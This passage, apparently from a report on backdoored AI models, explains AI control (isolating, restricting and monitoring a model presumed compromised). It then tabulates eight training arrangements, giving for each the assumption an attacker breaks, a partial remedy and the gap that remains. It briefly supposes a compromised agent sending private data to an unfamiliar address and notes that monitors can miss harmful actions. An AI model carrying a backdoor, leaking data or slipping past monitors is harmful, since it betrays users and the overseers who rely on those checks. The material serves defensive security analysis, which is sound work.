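Some protections don't require knowing how a backdoor got into a model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which means limiting and monitoring a model in use on the assumption that it may be compromised. A company could run an agent in an isolated environment, let it do only narrow tasks, and block suspicious actions before they take effect. AI control works better for an agent that sends private data to an unfamiliar address than for a classifier that misreads a road sign, because the wrong label looks like any other label. These restrictions also make the system less useful, and a monitor can miss harmful actions.

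The table below shows which attackers remain uncovered in eight common training setups. Many developers fit several rows. A company might scrape its data, download its starting weights, and train on rented machines with AI-written code, and securing one of these does little to secure the others.

| Arrangement | Broken assumption | Partial remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pipeline with scraped data | None about the process; only the data are untrusted | Robust training and data filters | Too many poisoned examples, or triggers that violate the defence's assumption about the data |
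| Third-party libraries | The training code is honest | Fixed versions, code review, and comparison of each step with a signed record of its operations | Harmful code in an approved version, or a package that differs from the source code people reviewed |
| Rented hardware | The machine runs the program correctly and protects the result | Hardware attestation, replay on other machines, and signed checkpoints | Steps that nobody replays, and weaknesses in the hardware's isolation |
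| Outsourced training | The trainer runs the agreed algorithm | Verification of the run, with random numbers the trainer can't choose | A backdoor in a specification that the trainer wrote |
| Downloaded weights | The starting weights are clean | Inspection, a signed copy from a trusted author, or training from random weights | A dishonest author, a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, or one in the architecture |
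| Federated training | Every participant trains honestly | Robust aggregation, and limits on how often each participant takes part | Repeated updates that resemble honest ones, and poison spread across many participants |
| A hostile insider | The people who control the code, keys and checks are honest | Approval by several people, protected logs and an outside audit | Accomplices, and executives who can override the controls |
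| AI-written code | The code does only what its reviewers think it does | Human review, tests, and review by unrelated models | More code than people can read closely, and flaws that author and reviewer share |
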